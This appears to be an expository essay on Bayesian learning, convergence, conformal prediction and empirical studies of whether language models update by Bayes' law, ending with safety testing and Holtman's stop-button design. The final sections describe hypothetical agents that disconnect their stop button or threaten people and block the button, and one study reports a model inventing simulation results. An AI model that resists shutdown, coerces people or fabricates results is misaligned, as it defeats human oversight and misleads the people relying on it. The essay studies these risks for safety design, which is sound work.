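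Critics have long objected that convergence only concerns a long run we will not live to see. Lin replies that a judgement about an enormous sample is a thought experiment, like the philosopher's brain in a vat, which nobody dismisses for being unrealistic. Conditioning then carries the judgement over to small samples, since the same prior governs both. This shows that convergence is relevant to the present, but it constrains a learner's present beliefs only slightly. If Learner A had initially given "all ravens are black" a probability of 10^−100, it would still converge, but it would need to see 333 black ravens in a row before that probability passed one half. However long the record, some convergent learner is still badly wrong at the end of it. An engineer needs a bound on how fast the learner converges, which Solomonoff's inequality provides and Lin's requirement does not.

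Another complaint is that an agent with a bad prior can't improve it without breaking the rule of conditioning, since no new evidence has arrived. Lin answers that this would count equally against almost every other requirement on priors. He treats conditioning as part of an ideal, which may not settle what an agent should do once it has fallen short of that ideal. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage similarly advised that, when a new theory is invented, an agent should assign probabilities as if it had considered the theory from the start and had changed its probabilities since then only by conditioning. The difficulty hardly arises for an engineer, who chooses the prior before the machine begins to learn.

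A learner can also converge without being Bayesian. *Learning Probabilities* (Baltag, Rafiee Rad and Smets, 2019) describes a learner that gives each of a set of possible distributions a plausibility and believes the most plausible one. The plausibilities needn't add up to any particular total. After each observation, the learner multiplies each distribution's plausibility by the probability that distribution gave to the observation. If it starts by favouring the most even distribution, it believes at first that a coin is fair, and after three heads in a row it believes the chance of heads is about 0.83. The initial plausibilities could instead favour simple distributions, which would build in Occam's razor.

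Baltag and colleagues prove that such beliefs almost surely end up as close as one likes to the truth. If the set is finite, the learner settles on the true distribution after finitely many observations. Their proof requires independent draws from a fixed distribution that has a plausibility above zero and belongs to the set (realizability). Convergence therefore doesn't follow from Bayes' law alone, nor does it require Bayes' law.

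### Adding up evidence consistently

A learner's conclusions shouldn't depend on how someone happened to divide the data into batches, a requirement that Cripps calls divisibility. Conditioning meets this requirement, and so do many other rules. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker use it to derive the rule that multiplies each prior probability by e^(−loss). They look for the new distribution q that minimises

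(average loss under q) + (distance of q from the prior)

The first part draws q towards hypotheses that fit the data, and the second keeps q a short distance from the learner's earlier beliefs, the prior. They prove that if the result must not depend on how the data are split into batches, this distance must be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under q of log(q/prior). The q that minimises the sum is then the prior times e^(−loss), rescaled to add up to 1.

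Suppose a designer chooses squared error as the loss for the valve agent. A hypothesis's loss is then the squared difference between the chance of a spill under that hypothesis (0.5 or 0.1) and the outcome (1 for a spill, 0 for a clean opening).

| Valve | Loss after a spill | e^(−loss) after a spill | Loss after a clean opening | e^(−loss) after a clean opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 0.779 |
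| sound | 0.81 | 0.445 | 0.01 | 0.990 |

If the weight on "faulty" starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.30 after a spill and falls to 0.16 after a clean opening. Bayes' law would give 0.556 and 0.122. The order of the openings makes no difference.

It is less clear whether the 0.30 is a probability. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that the rule is equivalent to conditioning if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they call the result a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among actions or predictors, and say it should not be read as a degree of belief.

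The paper also proposes a quick test, which sums e^(−loss) over all possible observations for each hypothesis and rejects the Bayesian reading if the totals differ. The valve agent fails, because the totals are 1.56 for "faulty" and 1.43 for "sound". But the test is too strict. The paper's own theorem permits an extra term that depends only on the data, and a suitable term makes the two totals equal. The agent's updates are therefore exactly those of a Bayesian who thinks that faulty valves spill 39 per cent of the time and sound ones 22 per cent. If the designer adds a third hypothesis, that the valve spills 30 per cent of the time, no such term can make all three totals equal. The updates then match a Bayesian's only if that Bayesian also gives some probability to a third outcome that never occurs.

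The distinction matters when someone uses the numbers. An agent that updates in this way but still predicts spills at rates of 0.5 and 0.1 now gives "faulty" a weight of 0.2 but expects to give it 0.19 after the next opening, so it lacks the martingale property and a bettor could exploit it. An engineer would have no justification for using 0.30 as the chance of a fault in a risk calculation, even if the rule had chosen good predictors. McAlinn and Takanashi also warn against using these rules to compare models as Bayesians do, by the total probability each gave to the data. Adding 1 to every loss multiplies that total by 0.37 without changing any of the weights.

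The requirement also doesn't fix how strongly the learner should respond. Multiplying every loss by 2 or by 0.1 gives another rule under which it makes no difference how the data are split into batches. With a true likelihood the scale is part of the model, but with a loss somebody has to choose it, as Grünwald and van Ommen did when they weakened the likelihood. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, show that this is not limited to probabilities. They study possibility functions, which give the best hypothesis a 1 and every other hypothesis a number up to 1. The numbers don't have to sum to 1, and complete ignorance is represented by giving every hypothesis a 1. Suppose the valve agent's possibilities are 0.25 for "faulty" and 1 for "sound". Multiplying them by the chances of a spill, 0.5 and 0.1, gives 0.125 and 0.1, and dividing both by the larger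 gives 1 and 0.8.

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive this rule from five requirements. Splitting the data into batches must make no difference, and it must not matter whether the learner discards a hypothesis before or after an update. A greater loss must lower a hypothesis's standing. A loss that is the same for every hypothesis must change nothing, and adding a constant to all the losses must not matter. With at least three hypotheses, these requirements force the form prior × e^(−w × loss), followed by rescaling, but leave the strength w open. Choosing the w that makes the data look most compatible with the prior doesn't help. As they put it, "one cannot learn how well one knows something", because this method always picks the smallest w allowed.

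A loss-based rule also makes it easy to withdraw evidence. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) studies how a learner should remove data it has absorbed, for example if a sensor turns out to be broken. The learner can multiply each hypothesis's probability by e^(+loss) and rescale. For the original valve agent, dividing the odds of 1.25 by 5 restores the starting odds of 0.25. This method can't restore a hypothesis whose probability has fallen to exactly zero.

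The requirement becomes more restrictive if the result must not depend on the order of the evidence, as well as not on how it is batched. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, studies learners that can partially trust an observation. One such learner moves part of the way from its old probabilities to those it would get by conditioning on the observation. With half trust in a report of a spill, the valve agent's probability moves from 0.2 to 0.38. If one witness reports a spill and another denies it, and the agent half trusts both, its probability ends at 0.25 or 0.36, depending on which witness spoke last.

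Bayesian learners whose hypotheses rule nothing out don't have this problem. Richardson proves that they are a special case of learners that follow the slope of a loss, where the loss is a simple average over hypotheses. Jeffrey's rule falls outside this class. Richardson adds that indifference to order may be a drawback, since brains and neural networks give more weight to recent data, which is arguably the best policy for a learner with little memory or in a changing environment. In principle, a Bayesian can avoid this drawback if somebody gives it hypotheses about when things change. If its hypotheses say when a seal might crack, for example, a run of late spills points to a crack, and the agent can still process the dated entries in any order.

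### Coverage

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, is less demanding than the other constraints. It requires the learner to give a range of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated frequency. The learner can use any predictor, Bayesian or not.

Suppose a predictor forecasts the level of a tank after each filling, and an engineer will accept a 10 per cent error rate. The engineer sets aside 99 fillings that the predictor has not learned from, records how far each forecast was off, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 4 cm, every new forecast gets a range of 4 cm on either side, so a forecast of 120 cm becomes "116 to 124 cm".

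If nothing distinguishes the new filling from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 4 cm. This proof needs no prior, and it doesn't need the predictor's model to be true. A bad predictor makes larger errors and so gets a wider range. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression learner greatly overestimated its own accuracy, but this method would have given it a range that contained the true value as often as claimed.

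The count relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. This assumption fails if the seal wears out. It can also fail if the agent changes its behaviour after the engineer collects the 99 cases, because the new fillings no longer resemble the old ones. Choosing between actions can make errors more likely even when nothing else has changed. Suppose the agent gets ranges for ten possible actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and takes the action that looks best. If the errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one range is wrong, and an action may look best because its range is wrong.

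The 90 per cent is also an average over all cases. If pressure surges make up a tenth of fillings, the ranges could be right for every ordinary filling and wrong for every filling during a surge. It is also an average over possible sets of 99 cases, and for any one set the true rate typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 points. With only 99 cases, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent unless it returns a range that includes everything. An engineer who wants at most one error in a million needs at least 999,999 cases.

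Later versions relax the assumption. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the range after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success, which brings the long-run error rate to its target for any sequence of outcomes. But a method can be right 90 per cent of the time by giving a range that includes every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time. The target therefore has to be combined with an incentive to keep the ranges narrow.

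Bayes' law doesn't guarantee coverage. A Bayesian's 90 per cent ranges are right 90 per cent of the time, on average, if its prior and hypotheses are accurate, but the learner with two hypotheses about a fair coin had no such guarantee. Coverage and Bayes' law conflict only if someone treats the 90 per cent as the agent's degree of belief about a particular case. For example, an agent that has just seen a pressure surge may have good reason to think today's range is wrong.

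### Combining the constraints

A designer can meet most of these requirements in one machine. The hypotheses could be short programs that take the action as an input, with the shorter ones weighted more heavily. If the machine conditions on its record, evidence adds up consistently. If one of the programs is true, the forecasts converge for the actions the machine keeps taking. The designer can then measure the machine's errors on separate cases and attach conformal ranges to its forecasts.

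By Cripps's theorem, a designer who wants both divisibility and the martingale property must use Bayes' law, and one who weakens the evidence to guard against false hypotheses has to give up the martingale property.

Settling on an answer also conflicts with keeping up with change. Suppose a valve spills in 100 of its first 1,000 openings, then its seal cracks and it spills half the time. The fraction of all openings that spilled would converge if the spill rate were constant, but 100 openings after the crack it has risen only from 0.1 to 0.14. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome covers most of the distance to 0.5 within 20 openings, but on a valve with a constant spill rate of 0.3 it keeps fluctuating by about 0.1. A Bayesian learner with hypotheses about cracking could do better than either, but it would need a longer list of hypotheses and more computation.

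Coverage is hard to combine with learning. The more an agent explores and improves its plans, the less its next case resembles the 99 the engineer set aside. The engineer can freeze the predictor and the agent's way of choosing actions while collecting new cases, but the agent doesn't improve in the meantime.

The two guarantees at least rest on different assumptions. If the valve has a worn seal that none of the programs describes, the machine's forecasts may never converge. The conformal ranges will still be right nine times in ten, provided the seal was equally worn when the engineer collected the cases. If the seal cracks afterwards, both guarantees can fail.

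## Whether trained language models update as Bayes' law says

A designer can build Bayes' law into a learner, but capable learners might also come to follow it without anyone intending it. The argument from exploitation gave only weak reasons to expect this. Pressure to predict accurately is a more likely cause, and large language models are the obvious place to look for its effects. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it to make these probabilities accurate but don't normally program it to weigh hypotheses.

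### Two kinds of learning

During training, a program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights then stay fixed, but the network's predictions still change as a user adds text to its input, the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, contrast this in-context learning with the in-weights learning that happens during training. In Holtman's terms, the training program is one learner, with the training text as its record, and the fixed network is another, with the prompt as its record.

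Developers mostly train language models by gradient descent, which changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the latest errors fastest. This differs from conditioning, partly because the order of the data can change the result. Suppose a tiny network's only weight is its estimate of the chance that a valve will spill, and each step moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. If it starts at 0.2, a spill followed by a clean opening takes it to 0.252, while a clean opening followed by a spill takes it to 0.262. The valve agent would reach the same probability in either order. Real training shuffles the data and usually shrinks the steps, which makes order matter less, but the program still keeps one setting of the weights instead of a probability for every setting.

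Changing the weights can make a network's answers more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained language models on synthetic texts and found that the models' degrees of belief were inconsistent. The degrees of belief gradually became coherent as the models trained further on texts they had generated themselves. But Betz and Richardson had designed the original texts carefully, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary training. Most other experiments concern in-context learning.

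### Why accurate prediction might lead to Bayes' law

Suppose a network trains on the records of a million valves. A fifth of the valves are faulty and spill half the times they are opened, and the rest spill a tenth of the time, but the records don't show which are which. About 180,000 records begin with a spill, 100,000 of them from faulty valves and 80,000 from sound ones. In 50,000 + 8,000 = 58,000 of these, or 32 per cent, the second opening also spills. The network's loss is therefore lowest if, after one spill, it predicts a 0.32 chance of another, the same figure the valve agent got by conditioning.

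Nobody gave this network explicit information about faults or priors. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* states the general point that the predictor with the lowest average error over a given mixture of tasks is by definition Bayes-optimal. Its prior for each task is that task's frequency in training. *Everything Is Prediction* applies this to language, treating the training text as a mixture of hidden "concepts" and the prompt as evidence about which concept is present.

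The argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions after rare sequences. Only about 195 of the million records would begin with ten spills in a row, so a network could predict badly after ten spills and still have almost the lowest possible loss. The valve agent would be nearly certain of a fault by then, and an engineer would very much want the right answer.

The argument also applies to the network's predictions of text, which may differ from the best conclusions about the world. If people in the training text react too weakly to evidence, the network lowers its loss by reproducing their mistake. For example, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains student models to imitate various teachers on tasks that include identifying a hidden circuit by asking questions. One teacher, an ordinary language model called Llama 3.1 70B, got only 69 per cent of the bits right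 in its answers about the circuit. Its students still had the lowest loss of any, because this teacher was the easiest to predict.

### The first proposal and the martingale tests

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that language models already learn from their prompts in this way. A long document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a network can predict it better by inferring them. When a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, the network can infer what the examples share in the same way. The paper supported this with theory and with a small artificial dataset, on which two kinds of network learned from examples in the prompt. The networks' performance also depended on the order of the examples. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first Bayesian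 interpretation of in-context learning, and several others followed.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea with the martingale property. They gave a model a list of outcomes, such as 50 coin tosses, and had it continue the list one toss at a time, adding each generated toss to the prompt. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the martingale property requires that they not shift the model's forecast on average. If they do, the model is treating its own output as evidence. The paper gives the example of a drug company that uses a model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial. Without the martingale property, the model's forecast for a patient could depend on how many invented patients came before.

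They ran three tests:

- The average of the generated values should stay the same along the list. This detects drift.
- A generated value should be as strongly related to a value much later in the list as to the next one. For a Bayesian who thinks that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, one more head is evidence about the coin's bias, which affects every later toss equally. A model that mostly copied its last few outputs would fail.
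- The spread of the estimates across repeated continuations should shrink at the right rate as the original list grows. If the list is four times as long, the spread should be about half as wide.

The tests covered models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 and used coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients' symptoms. With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model, though GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. On the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. In the third test, the spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Weakening the evidence by a fixed power, as in SafeBayes, can't explain this result, because it would widen the spread but the spread would still shrink at the Bayesian rate.

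Failures on long lists are weaker evidence against Bayesian learning than failures on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model that departed from Bayesian learning at 1 per cent of steps would do so at least once in 22 per cent of continuations of 25 tosses and 63 per cent of those of 100. Small lapses are a less plausible explanation for the failures on short lists. Even passing the tests would not have shown that a model predicts well, because a model that always gives heads a probability of one half has the martingale property but never learns that a coin is biased.

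*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the same property using the probabilities a model assigns to tokens instead of the tokens it generates. This removes sampling noise, which can hide a change in the model's forecast or be mistaken for one.

### Small networks with known answers

The best evidence for the argument from prediction comes from networks trained on a single artificial problem. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only 2 to 3 million weights. The researchers could calculate each problem's exact posterior, and each problem had too many possible cases for the networks to memorise.

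In one problem, the network had to track a hidden process as it moved among five states and gave off one of five signals at each step. The follow-up paper *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that the networks' probabilities differed from the exact posterior by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.05 bits. The networks also did well on sequences longer than those in training.

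These networks computed what Bayes' law requires, at least for practical purposes. But the test problems came from the same kind of process as the training data, so the results also count as good prediction on familiar data. The valve example shows why good prediction and Bayesian updating should coincide on such data. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that transformers can carry out Bayesian updates when the problem is well specified. A general language model trains on a vast mixture of texts and is then given problems that its training may hardly have covered.

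### Whether larger models come closer

If capable learners tend towards Bayes' law, larger models should follow it more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five families of models. In one example, the text says that someone prefers reading social observers, and the model gives probabilities that the person's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. In separate runs, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each author before the remark, and the probability it gave the remark given each author. From these, Bayes' law determines how far the remark should shift the odds between the two authors.

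Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between the expected and actual movements, both on a logarithmic scale, across 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights. Across models, the correlation rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906) and was higher in models that scored better on four of six standard benchmarks. The correlation did not rise significantly during training in the one model family where the researchers could check.

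This is the most direct support for the forecast, but a learner can have a high correlation without following Bayes' law. The learner that multiplies its odds by the square root of the Bayesian factor would have a correlation of exactly 1, because its movements are always half the right size on this scale. The language models' movements were also too small, between 0.30 and 0.48 of the expected size in the models for which the paper lists figures. For the largest Qwen model, evidence that should multiply the odds by 5 multiplied them by about 2.2. The slope was closer to 1 in most of the larger models, but all of them still moved too little. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in measuring the expected movements, which would flatten the slope.

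The test compares a model's probabilities with one another, so it can't show whether they are accurate. The models tested had been through only basic training on text, and none had more than about 15 billion weights. Developers normally train a model further to follow instructions, which changes what it learns to produce. Falck and colleagues suggest this further training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the older GPT-3.

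### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task for which they could calculate the best possible answers. A model acts as a booking assistant for five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the simulated user preferred. There are 624 possible users, who differ in how much they care about departure time, duration, stops and price. An assistant that initially treats all 624 as equally likely and then updates by Bayes' law picks the preferred flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five.

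The untrained models learned little from the user's choices. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent accuracy, close to the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 per cent, and the best of them, Llama 3 70B, from 45 to 58. People rose from 39 to 47. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest option.

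Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the models further, in two ways. One version of each learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user preferred. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes.

| Accuracy after five rounds | No further training | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
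| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong. In the first round, the correct answer depends on what the user wants, which the model can't yet know. The assistant's guess depends only on information the model has also seen, so the model can learn the method behind it. What the models learned also carried over to choosing hotels and to shopping for real products, where writing an exact Bayesian model would be difficult. This suggests that they had learned more than a set of answers about flights.

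The middle column matters most for the forecast. With unlimited data and a perfect training method, a model that learned to predict the users' true choices would also weigh the 624 users by Bayes' law. With ten interactions per user, the models fell well short of this, and training them to imitate a Bayesian brought them much closer. At this scale, the choice of training data made a large difference.

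### Inside the trained models

A model can give the same recommendations as a Bayesian but arrive at them by a different method. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Qiu's versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on right answers. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over the third. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

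The researchers next used probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, to read what each version had inferred about the user. These inferences became readable in the middle layers of both versions, and the Bayesian-trained version's inferences were closer to the assistant's.

Information can be readable inside a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also replaced part of the activity with a pattern representing a different preference. They measured whether the recommendation changed when it should under Bayes' law, and only then. The Bayesian-trained version was right 77 per cent of the time on a balanced test where guessing would give about 50. The other version scored 52 per cent, so it seems to make little use of what it has inferred.

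In another comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best recommendation directly from the inferences they had read off. This raised agreement with the assistant from 84 to 86 per cent for the Bayesian-trained version, and from 69 to 78 per cent for the other version. The Bayesian-trained version therefore acts on its inferences almost as well as it could, and most of its remaining errors come from the inferences themselves.

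The network probably doesn't update round by round. When the researchers blocked the flow of information so that each round could only revise the previous round's result, agreement fell to 56 per cent. When they let the network gather the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68 per cent. Conditioning gives the same answer either way, so this doesn't count against calling the result Bayesian, but an engineer who looked for a stored prior that changes after each observation might not find one. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not "a genuine Bayesian decision maker". All the models in this comparison are small and date from 2024.

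### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether this reasoning moves a model's opinion in a predictable direction. Another model, GPT-4o, read each chain and estimated the confidence it expressed at the beginning and at the end. The score is the slope M in

change in confidence = M × initial confidence + constant

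For a Bayesian with accurate expectations, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, which covered six models, three kinds of instruction and three subjects. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting events, 0.09 for judging scientific papers and 0.10 for disputed questions of value. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, no set-up had a slope significantly different from zero.

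He and colleagues also found that set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. With a score of zero, the forecasts were slightly better than always answering one half, and with a score of 0.04 they were worse. The score therefore gives some indication of accuracy as well as consistency, though not for the scientific papers.

But a positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning is biased. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 for events that happen 80 per cent of the time and at 0.4 for events that happen 20 per cent of the time, and then finds conclusive evidence. Its confidence rises by 0.2 on average in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second, so M is 2, even if it conditioned perfectly. Its mistake was to start too close to 0.5. A model that habitually opened with cautious phrases and closed with firm ones would also get a positive score. The models tested were GPT-4o,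 Gemini 2.0 Flash, and versions of DeepSeek and Llama 4, all from 2025 or earlier.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Their main environment, ProteinWorld, uses eight protein classes with made-up names and properties, so the classes can't have appeared in any model's training data. The model chooses experiments, receives the results and gives a probability for each class. The prompt includes the prior and the exact probabilities that govern the experiments.

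Without a chain of reasoning, every model updated poorly. By the end, the models gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program's performance throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

The researchers tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on a harder version in which the likelihoods had no exact formula. Its responses identified the need for a simulation, but gave invented results when it couldn't run one. When it could write and run code, it came close to the correct posterior.

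This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' law when given the numbers and asked for a posterior, but weaker evidence that they follow it without being asked. A student who solves a probability exercise may still overreact to a news story. Filbry and colleagues also used a game of twenty questions about animals, and compared each model's conclusions with its own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped there too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

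They also looked for Dutch books in the models' forecasts of future events. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 sets of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and axiom. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a single set was incoherent for Gemma 4 31B. The models could evidently make their answers agree when the earlier ones were in the same conversation, but their answers across separate conversations did not come from a single set of probabilities.

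### Answers that only sound coherent

Agreement with Bayes' law can also be almost automatic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for priors, likelihoods and posteriors, and found that the posteriors were close to those Bayes' law gives from the stated priors and likelihoods. But 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite. With an infinite ratio, any prior above zero gives a posterior of 1, so a model that always answered "almost certain" would also have agreed closely with Bayes' law. Claude also gave the lowest possible ratings for fairness and justice to a person who reasoned in the Bayesian way.

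Models can follow other rules as readily as Bayes' law. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models weighed evidence for the prosecution and the defence. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with those Bayes' law gives, and still deviated when the models were told to follow it. When the researchers instead described a biased rule, such as one that favours conclusions the reasoner would like to be true, large models shifted their answers roughly as the rule predicts.

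A model that updates well at one stage may not keep doing so, or may not carry the gain through to the next stage. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found roughly Bayesian updating in games with hidden information, but the correlation with Bayes' law fell as play went on. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that better estimates of a hidden quantity did not reliably lead to better forecasts of what depended on it. A model's choices also may not match its statements, which is why *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests stated probabilities against actions.

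### An experiment that would settle it

The forecast is that more capable models will follow Bayes' law whatever their designers intend, so an experiment has to vary both capability and intention. Researchers could train four series of models of increasing size on the same text, without using a Bayesian teacher at any stage. They would give the first series no further training, train the second to follow instructions, reward the third for completing tasks, and reward the fourth for answers that people find confident and agreeable.

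The researchers would then give each model newly invented worlds like ProteinWorld, but would describe them in ordinary language and would not ask for probabilities. The model would choose among bets or actions with known payoffs, and the researchers would infer its probabilities from those choices. They would need to record its prior and its expectations about each possible observation before showing it any evidence, because otherwise almost any later change can look consistent with Bayes' law. Some worlds would have base rates very different from those in the training text, and some observations would be rare, so that a model could not succeed by repeating familiar predictions.

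The main result would be the slope that Imran and colleagues measured and the scatter of individual updates around it. If the slope approached 1 and the scatter shrank as models grew in all four series, even in the unfamiliar worlds, the forecast would be right. If this happened only in some series, or only when a prompt asked for a posterior, then whether models follow Bayes' law would depend on how people train and use them. Imran and colleagues have covered part of the first series, up to about 15 billion weights, and found a slope below one half.

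## How a constraint on learning can raise confidence in safety

Capable learners may not come to follow Bayes' law by themselves, so a designer who wants them to must build it in. Holtman offers a reason to do so, based on the limits of testing. In a complex environment, nobody can compare the predictor L with the real environment S for every observational record, state and action, and an accident may happen in an untested case. A proof that the learner satisfies, or nearly satisfies, a further reasonableness constraint may therefore increase confidence that the learner is safe or effective.

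Holtman doesn't explain how the proof would raise confidence in safety. A constraint could let an engineer deduce something about untested cases from tested ones. It could also raise confidence without any such deduction, if learners that satisfy it tend to predict well.

### Why a stop button needs a good predictor

In Holtman's stop-button design, the agent plans its actions in a simulated world where pressing the button has no effect on it. In the real world, pressing the button makes the agent do nothing from then on. Preventing a press does not by itself improve the outcome in the simulated world, so the agent has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing the button.

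The simulated world is designed to be wrong about the button, but it needs to be right about nearly everything else. Suppose the agent drives a heavy trolley over a floor duct that contains the button's cable. If L wrongly predicts that the duct's cover will hold, the agent may disconnect its own stop button even though it had no reason to. Another interlock guards against a sudden growth in the agent's power by stopping the agent if the total reward it expects exceeds a limit. The agent calculates this expectation with L, so the interlock may fail to trigger if L underestimates what a plan will achieve.

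Even perfect predictions would not make the agent safe. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might correctly predict that people will help if it threatens them, and that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button. Holtman recommends that people watch for this so they can reach the button in time. He adds that no technique can eliminate the risk of failure, so a powerful agent needs several redundant safety mechanisms. A constraint on learning can strengthen only the mechanisms that rely on prediction.

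### How many tests it takes

An environment with a hundred features, each either present or absent, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A computer that tested a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to try a single action in all of them. The learner can also return a different predictor for each record, so an exhaustive test would have to start again whenever the record grew.

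Engineers test a sample instead. A predictor that fails in a fraction p of cases will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, this probability falls to 0.05 after about 3 million trials. An engineer who sees no failures in 3 million trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. At one filling per minute, the trials would take 5.7 years. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim.

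A Bayesian who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees 3 million trials without a failure, still gives only about a 50% chance that the next 3 million will also have no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor stays the same. An agent that learns from every filling has a slightly different predictor each time, so the result strictly applies only if the engineer stops it from learning. The engineer could instead treat a whole course of learning as one trial, but would then need 3 million such courses.

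Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed testing an AGI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the software only just met this standard, one copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

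They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after programmers removed one bug to 0.00077 after they removed six. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard. At ten inputs per second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating from a falling error rate during a machine's training has the same weakness, because the remaining failures become rarer and take longer to find.

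Testing takes less time for a system that acts rarely. If the system takes one input a day, and a simulator can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure for testing time falls to 1.3 years. They doubted this would help much in practice, partly because a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined other evidence, including good engineering practice and the use of redundant programs. Combining all the evidence supported stronger claims, but in some applications these still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that their basic message still held after 20 years. Requirements had become stricter in some fields. For example, the protection system of a proposed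 British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B.

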